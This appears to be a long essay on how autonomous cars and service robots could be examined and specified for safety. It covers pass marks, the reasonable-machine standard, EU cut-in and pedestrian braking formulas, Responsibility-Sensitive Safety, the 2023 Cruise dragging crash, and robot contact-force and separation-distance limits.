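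The way developers test autonomous cars only loosely matches the stages of a pilot's examination. Developers typically start with simulation, in which the software makes a huge number of choices without having to explain any of them. They then move to a closed track, to public roads with a safety driver, and finally to a driverless service. Simulation therefore replaces the interview, which is an improvement for cars because a simulator can show a child running out from behind a van a thousand times, a little earlier or faster each time, without hurting anyone.

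On real streets, an examiner could wait years to see how a car handles a dilemma, and can't responsibly create one with real pedestrians. Even ordinary trials put people at risk who never agreed to take part. Millar and Heppner (2023), in *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, want developers to adopt some of the protections that medical research gives its subjects: public reporting of harmful events, informed consent, and rules for ending an experiment. They don't ask for randomised trials or onerous testing before release. Reporting and stopping rules seem quite practical for a robotaxi company, but it is hard to see how passing pedestrians could give informed consent.

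A trial in Berlin in June 2026 closely resembled Krzanowski and Trombik's third stage. Edgar, a research car from the Technical University of Munich, drove a route through city traffic three times while three teams from TÜV, Germany's network of inspection bodies, assessed it independently, All About Industries reported. The car drove safely within the test area but lacked the remote technical supervision it would need for regular service. Three trips can't establish much about a car's safety, and the trial was largely a test of the assessment method. Germany approves such vehicles in two steps, first the vehicle type and then the area where it will operate, so a pass in Berlin wouldn't automatically apply in Hamburg.

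The apprenticeship is most like driving with a human on board. Germany's current trials of driverless vehicles start with a safety driver, who will no longer be needed after about two years, according to TÜV NORD's *Are things finally on the move?* (2026). But supervision isn't always much protection. The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a human backup driver (Fortune, 2024). Unlike a junior airline pilot, who shares the work with a captain, a safety driver watches a machine that rarely needs help, and it is difficult to stay alert for hours doing this.

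If a careful safety driver brakes early, the examiner doesn't learn whether the car would have braked in time, although engineers can estimate this by replaying the event in simulation. Removing the driver changes the task, because the car must then handle the situations in which she would have taken over. Krzanowski and Trombik describe the apprenticeship both as closely supervised and as a test of acting without supervision, but car developers have to treat supervised and unsupervised testing as separate steps.

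### One examination for a whole fleet

Every pilot has to take the examination, but Krzanowski and Trombik think examiners need to test only selected machines, because the maker can copy what those machines have learned to the rest of a compatible class. They add that later generations could inherit this experience, so testing wouldn't have to start from scratch with each new version.

If two cars have the same software, sensors and maps, a result for one is good evidence about the other, apart from differences such as a dirty or badly aligned camera. This is a real advantage over human licensing, but identical cars also share faults. One bad rule in a fleet's software can cause thousands of cars to make the same mistake at the same kind of junction on the same morning, whereas a pilot's bad habit endangers only the passengers on that pilot's flights.

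A pass is much less reliable when updated software inherits it. A Waymo car that had passed an examination in July 2025 would have kept its certificate after the August update but no longer have waited reliably for school buses. The pass should therefore apply to a particular software version on particular hardware. The TÜV Association, which represents the inspection bodies, wants a digital record for each vehicle that lists software versions, safety updates and inspection results over its lifetime.

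Machines that keep learning in service are even harder to test. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), from the US defence research institute IDA, notes that such a system's response to the same input can change over time, which makes comprehensive testing impractical. It proposes instead that the licensing authority gather evidence throughout development and operation, and license the machine only within the limits that testing has identified.

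### Seventy per cent of what?

Krzanowski and Trombik suggest that a panel of judges could review the results, and they consider using a 70% mark taken from Turing. In 2017 they called it a "fail score" and asked what it would mean to have a 30% ethical agent. In 2021 they called it a pass score and asked about a 70% ethical agent. They conclude that any mark below 100% would be arguable, and admit that they aren't sure how to grade the test.

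The number comes from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years computers would play his game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Such a machine would fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this prediction from the test and treats both the percentage and the time limit as adjustable.

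Krzanowski and Trombik read Turing's forecast as a scoring rule, as do several accounts described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. But Turing also asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as when a man pretends to be a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to Turing (1950), *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, treats that comparison as part of the scoring. On either reading, the score measures how often a machine deceives someone, which has no bearing on how often it may hit a person.

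A single percentage would be misleading whatever test produced it. Suppose two delivery robots each face 100 situations. The first blocks a narrow pavement for a few seconds in ten of them and handles the rest well. The second makes only one mistake, but it drives into a small child. They score 90% and 99%, so with a pass mark of 95% the first robot would fail and the more dangerous one would pass. The score also depends on how many easy situations the examiner includes. If the first robot also faced 900 situations on an empty pavement and handled them all correctly, it would score 99% without having improved.

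The British driving test deals with this by grading the severity of mistakes. A learner can pass with up to 15 minor faults, but fails for a single serious or dangerous one. Sivak and Schoettle similarly say that young American drivers must get through the stages of their licence "without a major failure". Examiners of machines could do the same, as long as they mark the choice and not just the result. A robot that rolls into the road without looking has made a serious mistake even if the road is empty.

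This also makes Krzanowski and Trombik's 100% requirement less daunting. An examiner can reasonably demand that a machine commit no serious fault in the examination, while tolerating some clumsiness. A perfect score wouldn't guarantee that the machine never harms anyone outside the examination, but their second objective doesn't require such a guarantee.

### The reasonable machine

Someone still has to decide what counts as a serious fault. The 2017 paper includes a promising standard for this, which the 2021 version leaves out. Courts judge whether people were careless by comparing them with a reasonable person in the same circumstances, and Krzanowski and Trombik suggested applying that standard to machines as a "reasonable machine rule". They also considered a standard based on the just person, who gives everyone their due, but an examiner would find it harder to use because it depends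 on a person's disposition and on which school of ethics one follows.

The reasonable person standard suits machines fairly well because it is mainly about conduct. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the caution of an ordinarily prudent man. A court or examiner can compare a robot's conduct with that standard without asking whether the robot has any judgement.

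The standard can also be applied to circumstances that rule-writers did not foresee. NHTSA is in effect applying it by investigating whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica was cautious enough for a street outside a school.

Critics have attacked the reasonable-person rule "on all sides", as Krzanowski and Trombik acknowledge, and applying it to machines adds difficulties. Courts usually apply the rule after an accident, when everyone knows what went wrong, but an examiner has to apply it beforehand. It is also unclear what abilities the reasonable machine should be assumed to have. A human driver might be excused for missing a cyclist behind the car because people can't look in every direction at once, but it would be absurd to excuse a car whose sensors cover that area. On the other hand, a car may fail to recognise that a man at the kerb is drunk, which a human may see at a glance.

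Reasonable people also break the law. Sivak and Schoettle give the example of joining a motorway at the speed limit when everyone else is going much faster, which can be more dangerous than speeding. They ask whether a car should pass its licensing test by obeying such laws or by disobeying them, a question that must be answered before an examiner can mark the manoeuvre.

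## Specifying safe choices for self-driving cars

The people who write a driverless car's specification have to decide whether it should break the speed limit to join a motorway safely. They can write the specification in three main ways. They can set an outcome target, such as a maximum number of injuries per million miles. They can describe a reference driver and require the car to do at least as well. Or they can write explicit rules of motion, with distances, speeds and braking rates.

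For the street with the parked van, an explicit rule might limit the car to 15 mph when it passes within a metre of the van. A reference driver standard would require the car to slow down about as much as a good human driver does. An outcome target would let engineers choose the speed, provided that few people got hurt over the year. European regulators now use a mixture of all three.

### Counting injuries

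An outcome target comes closest to what most people care about, and it lets engineers choose how to meet it. The EU's indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation is one example. Britain also considered an outcome target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the principles that ministers will use to authorise driverless cars, explains why the draft principles contain no such target. Early British deployments will be too small to give statistically meaningful results. Human collision rates differ between types of road, and some police forces have recorded collisions unreliably, so it isn't clear what rate the cars should have to beat. Ministers also have to decide whether to authorise the cars before their collision figures are available.

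A single total also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and a driverless fleet doing the same driving would injure 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. The total falls from 100 to 70, but the number of injured pedestrians doubles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) includes this kind of risk transfer among several reasons why being safer than human drivers overall isn't enough. To prevent it, the British draft includes the principle that driverless vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

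### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules of June 2026 require a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, though only "as a general concept". British law also refers to "careful and competent" drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Competence is also different from care. A car that takes six attempts to park may never endanger anyone, but it isn't competent, and measuring how close it came to a crash wouldn't reveal the fault.

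The bodies that advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland offered the British government three possible standards for driverless cars: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a collision through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When a later consultation proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet even this one.

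A tester still has to find out how fast a competent and careful driver would pass a van. One way is to build a driver model, a program that calculates how such a person would respond to a given scenario. The tester runs the car and the model through the same events and compares the results. This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on the driver the modeller had in mind. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of these models, warns that a bad reference driver could lead testers to accept unsatisfactory cars. A good one must detect a risk early enough to avoid an unnecessarily harsh response, and be able to steer as well as brake.

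A specification of safe driving can easily leave out the choices a car makes before it has to react, such as its speed. Waymo's model of an attentive driver in Santa Monica apparently started at the robotaxi's own speed, so the comparison covered only reactions and not the choice of speed.

The other way is to list the behaviours of a good driver and check for each one, as a driving examiner does. Britain prefers this approach, and its ten draft principles include responding to hazards proactively, behaving predictably and adapting to road and weather conditions. Members of the public at government workshops also found it easier to describe good driving as behaviour than as a statistic, and one suggested using the advanced driving exam. The Dutch approval authority is considering a fairly exact version for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with someone who drives well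 enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Behaviours suit a wider range of situations than a driver model, which works only where somebody has modelled the driver, but they are vague. Under the requirement in the British draft for "timely and contextually appropriate action" in response to a hazard, two examiners could easily disagree about whether a car that passed the van at 18 mph had acted appropriately.

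In May 2026 Britain proposed that the guidance to the UN rules should allow both methods, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A later working document, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, does not presume that either is better and lets manufacturers combine them if they explain how they determined what a competent and careful driver would do. This flexibility is useful because a motorway lorry and a town shuttle may need different evidence. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the comparison its vehicle is most likely to pass, so an assessor should agree the comparison before seeing the results.

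### A car cutting in

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving driverless vehicles sets explicit rules for how a vehicle must move in some emergencies. The March 2026 amendment left the figures below unchanged for driving on the road.

Suppose a slower car moves into the lane just ahead of a driverless one. The rule depends on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before the two would meet if neither changed speed or path. It equals the gap between them divided by the closing speed. The European Commission requires the driverless car to avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle is more than 30 centimetres into the lane, the time to collision is at least

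*v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *t*/2

where *v* is the closing speed, *b* is the driverless car's braking, *r* is the time it takes to start braking and *t* is the time the brakes take to reach full force.

The formula is the stopping calculation from the van example, written in seconds. Braking at a rate *b* removes a closing speed of *v* over a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), and dividing that distance by *v* gives *v*/(2*b*) seconds. The car does not slow during the reaction time *r*, so all of *r* is added. The brakes are about half as effective during the time *t* they take to build up, which adds another *t*/2.

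For most vehicles, the regulation assumes *b* = 6 metres per second squared, *r* = 0.1 seconds and *t* = 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, the threshold is 0.69 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, a gap of about 8 metres. If the vehicle is carrying people who are standing or not wearing seat belts, *b* falls to 2.4 metres per second squared and *t* to 0.12 seconds. The threshold is then 1.74 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 1.90 seconds, a gap of about 16 metres.

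| Closing speed | Threshold for most vehicles | Threshold with standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |
| 20 km/h | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s | 1.90 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s | 3.05 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

The difference between the last two columns involves a value judgement. If a car cuts in 12 metres ahead of a driverless shuttle, with a closing speed of 30 km/h, the shuttle has to avoid the collision when everyone on board is wearing a seat belt, but not when people are standing. Braking at only 2.4 m/s², it would hit the car at a closing speed of about 15 km/h. The regulation in effect allows this collision to spare the passengers a hard stop that might throw them down the aisle, although the collision could knock some of them over anyway.

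For pedestrians and cyclists, however, the regulation keeps *b* at 6 even when people are standing on the shuttle. So it accepts the risk of falls in the aisle for the sake of a person on foot, but not for the sake of people in a car. This seems reasonable, since a car's occupants have seat belts and a metal shell around them. But it is a moral ranking of three groups of people, and nobody could derive it from the physics of braking. (The text leaves *t* at 0.12 seconds here. Read literally, that makes the threshold for pedestrians 0.85 seconds at 30 km/h, slightly stricter than for a vehicle whose passengers are all belted in, which may be a drafting slip.)

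The rule applies in all weather, including on wet roads, but only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. Below the threshold, the car may switch from trying to avoid the collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

A competent and careful human driver would fall well short of this standard. The same regulation's rules on turning across traffic allow other drivers 1.5 seconds to react. Using that figure for *r* instead of 0.1 would raise the threshold at 30 km/h from 0.94 to 2.34 seconds. A manufacturer that used a human reference driver for cut-ins could therefore justify a much worse car than the EU's formula allows.

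### Pedestrians in view and out of view

A driverless car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who is in plain view and crossing at no more than 5 km/h, a normal walking pace. For a cyclist, the maximum crossing speed is 15 km/h. A child running across the road is moving too fast for the guarantee to apply, but the car must still do what it can.

When something hides the pedestrian, as the van does, the car only has to slow by at least 20 km/h (about 12.4 mph) before it hits her. Because the rule measures the reduction in speed and not the speed of the impact, a car that complies can do far more harm than one that doesn't. A car that approaches at 30 mph complies if it hits the pedestrian at 17.5 mph, but one that approaches at 17 mph has to slow to about 4.6 mph. The Waymo car in Santa Monica approached at 17 mph and hit the girl at less than 6 mph, so the published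 figures don't show whether it would have met this rule.

The regulation's separate requirement to anticipate hidden pedestrians should rule out the faster car. That requirement sets no numerical limit, so an examiner has to judge the car by what a careful driver would do. Testers who relied only on the numerical rule would test the car's brakes and reaction time but not its choice of speed.

The rules for cars that park themselves are stricter. Under the 2026 amendment, the European Commission requires them to avoid *all* collisions with road users or obstacles in their path, at a top speed of 30 km/h. With the same braking assumptions as in the cut-in rule, a car that may meet a child three metres ahead can't be going faster than about 17 km/h. The rule therefore works as a speed limit that gets lower as the view gets shorter. This is practical in a car park, where a slow trip to a parking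 space matters little, but on a high street lined with parked cars it would make traffic very slow.

### Keeping a provably safe distance

Engineers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, tried to write rules of motion for driving in general. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes their system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The system starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

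The best-known result concerns the gap to the vehicle in front. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and might even be accelerating during that moment, and only then does it brake. To be sure of stopping in time, the rear car needs a gap of at least

*v*₁*r* + ½*ar*² + (*v*₁ + *ar*)²/(2*b*) − *v*₂²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *r* is the rear car's response time, *a* is the most it may accelerate in that time, *b* is the braking it can guarantee, and *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is the distance it needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping.

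For two cars travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second), with *r* = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8, the gap is 6.7 + 0.25 + 17.3 − 11.2, or about 13 metres.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must begin braking within its response time and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front. They reason that if the gap is safe now, the car can't crash before the gap becomes unsafe. Once the gap is unsafe, the required braking brings the car to another safe moment without a collision, and the same reasoning repeats from there. With several cars nearby, the driverless car works out the response to each one separately and follows the strictest.

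*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) presents the approach's distinctive merit as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that someone can check. A tester can measure the gap to the car ahead throughout a journey and record each time it is too short, even if no collision follows. A target based only on outcomes would miss a car that tailgates for a year without crashing.

The theorem's guarantee depends on the values chosen for it, though. If the car in front brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer applies and the rear car may hit it. Making *B* infinite would allow for a front car that stops instantly, but it would also widen the gap in the example from 13 to 24 metres, and other drivers would keep filling it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the values determine what one road user may assume about another. The proof also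 assumes that the rear car has detected the vehicle in front and measured its speed correctly.

### Blameless driving that hurts people

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never *causes* an accident and is cautious enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by other people. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot prevent one of them from swerving into it, and the only way to rule that out is to keep the car off the road.

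However, a car can contribute to accidents that harm people without being legally to blame for them. Suppose a driverless car brakes hard whenever a plastic bag blows across the road, and drivers who follow too closely run into the back of it. The law blames those drivers each time, so the car still has a clean record after fifty collisions, even though other road users would be safer without it. The fifth common-sense rule should catch some of these cases, because the car could have avoided the accidents by driving on, but only if the car recognises that the bag is harmless.

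Rules that assign responsibility can also penalise helpful actions. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) notes that a vehicle might help someone by departing from the prescribed response. For example, a car might ease off its brakes to avoid being crushed by a lorry behind, and a tester who checked only for compliance would fail it.

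*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses responsibility differently. Its planner adds up the risk that each possible path imposes on each road user, but discounts the risk to anyone who created the danger by breaking traffic rules. There is some fairness in this when a speeding driver endangers an innocent cyclist, but much less when a nine-year-old runs into the road. She has broken a rule, but no decent driver would count her injuries for less. Fault may matter to a court deciding who pays, but a safety specification is meant to prevent the injury, and EU rules already require manufacturers to plan for foreseeable mistakes by pedestrians.

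### When someone will be hurt whatever the car does

Philosophers and journalists have given a lot of attention to a rarer problem, in which the car can't brake in time and has to hit one person or another. For this situation, the EU regulation prohibits the car from weighing lives by personal characteristics and from putting the lives of its occupants above those of people outside the vehicle.

A German government ethics commission had reached similar conclusions in 2017. It ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical or mental constitution and rejected trading off victims against each other, but thought that programming a car to reduce the *number* of injuries might be justifiable. It also held that engineers cannot standardise genuine dilemmas in a way that is beyond ethical question. Koopman and Widen observe that the industry usually singles out the commission's requirement that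 automated driving reduce harm overall, and gives less attention to its other restrictions.

Public opinion does not entirely agree with the ban. In the Moral Machine survey, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, volunteers on a website chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. People from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions. On average they preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied, and respondents from several East Asian countries favoured the young less than others did. The volunteers were not a representative sample. Even a representative survey wouldn't settle whether the ban is right, because a majority may be willing to discount the lives of the elderly without being entitled to.

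Under the ban, a car can still take into account that someone is a child. Children are harder to see and more likely to run, so a car has good reason to slow down near them, and the EU's parking rules call for special care around children and prams. This care lowers the risk to the child without valuing the child's life above anyone else's. The preference for humans over animals is less settled in practice than the survey might suggest. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), in May 2026 experts working on the UN rules discussed a proposal to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

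In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued that dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit are too contrived to guide engineering or policy. To face one, a car would have to detect that a collision was certain, identify who was in each path, and still have enough control to choose between them. A car with that much information and control a second earlier could usually have braked. A test programme built around these dilemmas would focus on a choice that almost no car will ever make, and might neglect the approach speed that caused the danger.

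That seems right as a guide to test scenarios. A tester can check compliance with the ban more easily by inspecting what information the software uses than by staging a crash in which the car must hit either an elderly dummy or a child dummy. But ordinary driving also involves trade-offs between people. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, its software has to balance the distance to her against the distance to oncoming traffic. Each extra 20 centimetres for the cyclist shifts a small risk onto someone else, and a fleet makes that choice thousands of times a day. The braking limit for standing passengers involves the same kind of trade-off. A specification should state these choices openly, because they will affect many more people than the brake-failure cases in the survey.

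### A stop, and a fatal-looking fallback

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash that followed, using reports that Cruise had commissioned.

The light turned green, and a woman walked onto the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her own signal. While she was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The robotaxi's predictions for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at nearly 22 mph, and she ended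 up in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it. If the robotaxi had begun braking at that moment, it would have missed her. It sent the braking command half a second later, and it hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her.

The robotaxi then stopped, but about a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its software had lost track of her and classified the collision as a side impact, although her legs were visible to one of its cameras. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. She survived with severe injuries. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the car would not have dragged her if it had waited for those staff to confirm that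 it was safe to move.

The investigators Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure. The car did what its designers had programmed it to do after a minor collision, but in this situation that was a terrible choice. In its recall statement, reproduced by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise described the problem as the car pulling over "instead of remaining stationary".

A simple rule to stop and stay put would have been much better here, but it fails elsewhere. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with emergency crews, often, according to Koopman and Widen, because a car had stopped when it couldn't handle the situation. A concert once overloaded the mobile phone network and stranded a group of cars on a different street. A stopped car can block an ambulance, and stopping on a railway crossing can kill the passengers. Koopman suspects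 that public criticism of stranded cars encouraged the designers to make the cars clear the road so quickly after a crash.

The EU's wording doesn't fully resolve this. After an accident, the car should aim to stop and then reach a stable state that reduces the risk of a crash, in the safest possible place given "surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". That phrase doesn't cover a person under the car. The car must be confirmed to be in a safe state before it resumes normal driving, but its own checks are enough to confirm this. In San Francisco, the car's assessment of the crash was wrong.

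Koopman proposes the better condition that the car should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be underneath the car. A tester can test this with a scenario in which a dummy disappears below the bumper, to see whether the car stays still. A second scenario should put the car on a railway crossing after it has hit a loose bin, to see whether it can ask for help and get off the tracks in time.

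Koopman also shows how easily a reference driver can be used as an excuse. The technical report that Cruise commissioned seems to judge the early acceleration by the standard of a highly skilled robot, which could be confident that the woman would be out of the way. It then judges the late braking by the standard of a human, who couldn't have reacted faster. A competent and careful driver would have slowed down for the woman in the first place and wouldn't have needed to react so quickly.

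### Too cautious, or too obedient

A car that stopped for every shadow and waited for every pedestrian within sight of the road could pass all the collision tests above, but it would provoke the drivers behind it into risky overtaking. One respondent to the British consultation worried that human drivers would become more aggressive around machines that drove too cautiously. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only when nobody else will have to adjust their speed. Such a car would never change lanes in heavy traffic.

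The EU regulation requires cars to avoid disrupting the flow of traffic, but doesn't specify how much disruption is too much. Testers can address this by including scenarios in which the car should keep going, such as when a pedestrian stands at a bus stop looking at her phone or a carrier bag blows across the road. The car fails these scenarios if it brakes hard. Without them, a manufacturer can improve its score by making the car brake more readily, even when it doesn't need to.

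Traffic law helps specify some safe choices. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to slow down. Cruise's robotaxi instead accelerated because it relied on its prediction, and a tester could have marked that as a fault in any trial, whether or not anyone got hurt. NHTSA has also treated lawbreaking as a safety defect, even when human drivers break the same law every day. One recall covered an automated driving feature that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

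But a car can follow the most obvious rule and still make a dangerous choice. Another robotaxi in San Francisco entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing on red with its siren on, injuring a passenger. The green light permitted the robotaxi to go, but a different rule required it to give way. In other cases, no rule gives the right answer. If a fallen branch blocks the lane and the centre line is solid, a sensible human looks carefully, crosses the line and drives round. A strictly obedient car waits for the council to clear the branch, perhaps with an ambulance stuck behind it.

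The EU regulation requires cars both to comply with traffic rules and to give the highest priority to protecting human life. This suggests which requirement comes first when someone is in danger, but not what a car should do when nobody is in danger and it must cross a solid line to get past a fallen branch. Britain's legal test creates the same difficulty by requiring that a vehicle be able to travel "safely and legally". A human driver who crosses the line relies on the police to be sensible about it. A manufacturer would have to program the decision in advance, and an examiner could hardly pass a car for breaking a law that the test requires it to obey. Legislators could solve the problem by writing exceptions into traffic law, such as allowing any vehicle to cross a solid line to get past an obstruction when the driver or the software can see that the road ahead is clear.

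## Specifying safe choices for robots in homes, workplaces and public places

Traffic law sets out much of what other people expect of a driverless car, though it is a poor guide when a fallen branch blocks the road. There is no equivalent for a robot in a kitchen or a library. Engineers do have precise rules for how hard a robot may touch a person and how close it may come while moving, but they wrote most of them for factories, where the people nearby are adults who know what the robot does.

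### How hard a robot may touch someone

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025 to include ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The specification sets contact limits for each part of the body. A robot that traps someone's chest against a wall may press with no more than 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram suitcase. If the person can recoil from the blow, the limit doubles. The limit for the face is 65 newtons, and designers should prevent contact with the head wherever they reasonably can.

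A separate limit on pressure accounts for corners and edges. A push of 140 newtons through a flat pad of 2 square centimetres produces 70 newtons per square centimetre, which is within the limit of 120 for the breastbone. The same push through a corner of half a square centimetre produces 280, which exceeds the limit.

A designer can turn a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body as a spring. The energy of the impact, ½*μv*², goes into compressing the spring, which stores *F*²/(2*k*) when the force reaches *F*. The highest permissible speed is therefore

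*F*/√(*μk*)

where *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *μ* combines the two colliding masses (their product divided by their sum). For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 280/447, or 0.63 metres per second. At 1 metre per second it would strike with about 450 newtons, so it has to slow down before anyone can touch it.

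These limits rest largely on tests of when pressure starts to hurt healthy adults. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that industrial standards generally assume a healthy worker who knows the risks, whereas children and elderly people in public places may not see a hazard or be able to avoid it. ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, is a closer fit for public places. It covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to pets and property (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*). But Memmesheimer and colleagues treat it only as a candidate for public spaces, and say that no German safety standard applies to everyday encounters between robots and the public.

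### Keeping a distance

A robot that moves too fast to touch people safely has to keep away from them. In speed and separation monitoring, it tracks the people nearby and stops before anyone can reach it. The gap it needs is

*p*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + *vs*/2

where *p* is the person's speed towards the robot, *v* is the robot's speed, *r* is its reaction time and *s* is the time it takes to stop. The person keeps walking throughout. The robot travels at full speed while it reacts, then at half that speed on average while it brakes.

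Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed that safety engineers usually assume, while the robot moves towards her at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop. In that time she walks 0.64 metres, and the robot travels 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 while braking, so it must detect her when she is at least 0.9 metres away. The designer then adds allowances for how far a hand can reach before the sensor notices it, and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. For a child running at 3 metres per second, the distance is 1.45 metres before allowances. A robot that kept such distances in a small kitchen would hardly ever move, so home robots will probably have to travel slowly enough that bumping into someone does no harm.

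The formula also favours the fastest possible stop, which can spill a liquid the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22 degrees and spilled. When the software took the liquid into account, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop and the tilt fell to about 5 degrees. For the robot in the example above, the extra 0.14 seconds would add about 30 centimetres to the gap. A robot must therefore begin to stop earlier when it is carrying a full cup than when the cup is empty.

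### Robots that fall when someone cuts the power

For many machines, the simplest emergency stop is to cut power to the motors and let the brakes lock. A humanoid robot needs its motors to keep its balance, so the same stop can make it fall. If a robot 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, more than ten times the chest limit given above for the arm. A better response might be to step back, crouch and only then switch off, but that takes time and floor space. It also requires working control software, and someone may have pressed the stop button because the software seemed to be failing.

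Safety standards do not yet properly cover mobile robots that actively keep their balance, whether on legs or wheels. In 2025 an ISO group had a working draft of a standard for them, ISO 25785-1, but it is for industrial robots, so it would not settle the rules for a humanoid in someone's home.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that can already walk a humanoid across a room to put away a watering can. A second model plans the task and can trigger a stop if someone comes too close. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Engineers have to show how rarely a safety-rated function fails, and a common requirement for industrial robots is less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

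### From the laboratory to the park

Between 2023 and 2025, Memmesheimer and colleagues worked with a panel of robotics, safety and business experts to test three robots in increasingly realistic places. A Pepper humanoid recommended books in a library in Duisburg, an Angsa robot picked up cigarette ends and bottle caps in a Munich park, and an Adlatus robot swept a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station. Pepper never left its charging station, so the safety experts focused on the other two.

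Testers drove the park robot at 0.3 metres per second, its target speed in autonomous mode, into devices that compress like human tissue and record the force. The panel reported no impact above the acceptable force at that speed, but the robot exceeded that limit when it went faster under remote control. In the spring calculation, doubling the speed doubles the force. A specification that limits only the autonomous mode does not address this risk, although remote operators commonly take over when a robot gets stuck.

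Both cleaning robots stopped immediately when a tester pressed the emergency button. The underpass robot also stopped at the edge of a staircase, and its laser scanner detected the black cylinder that represents a person in dark clothing.

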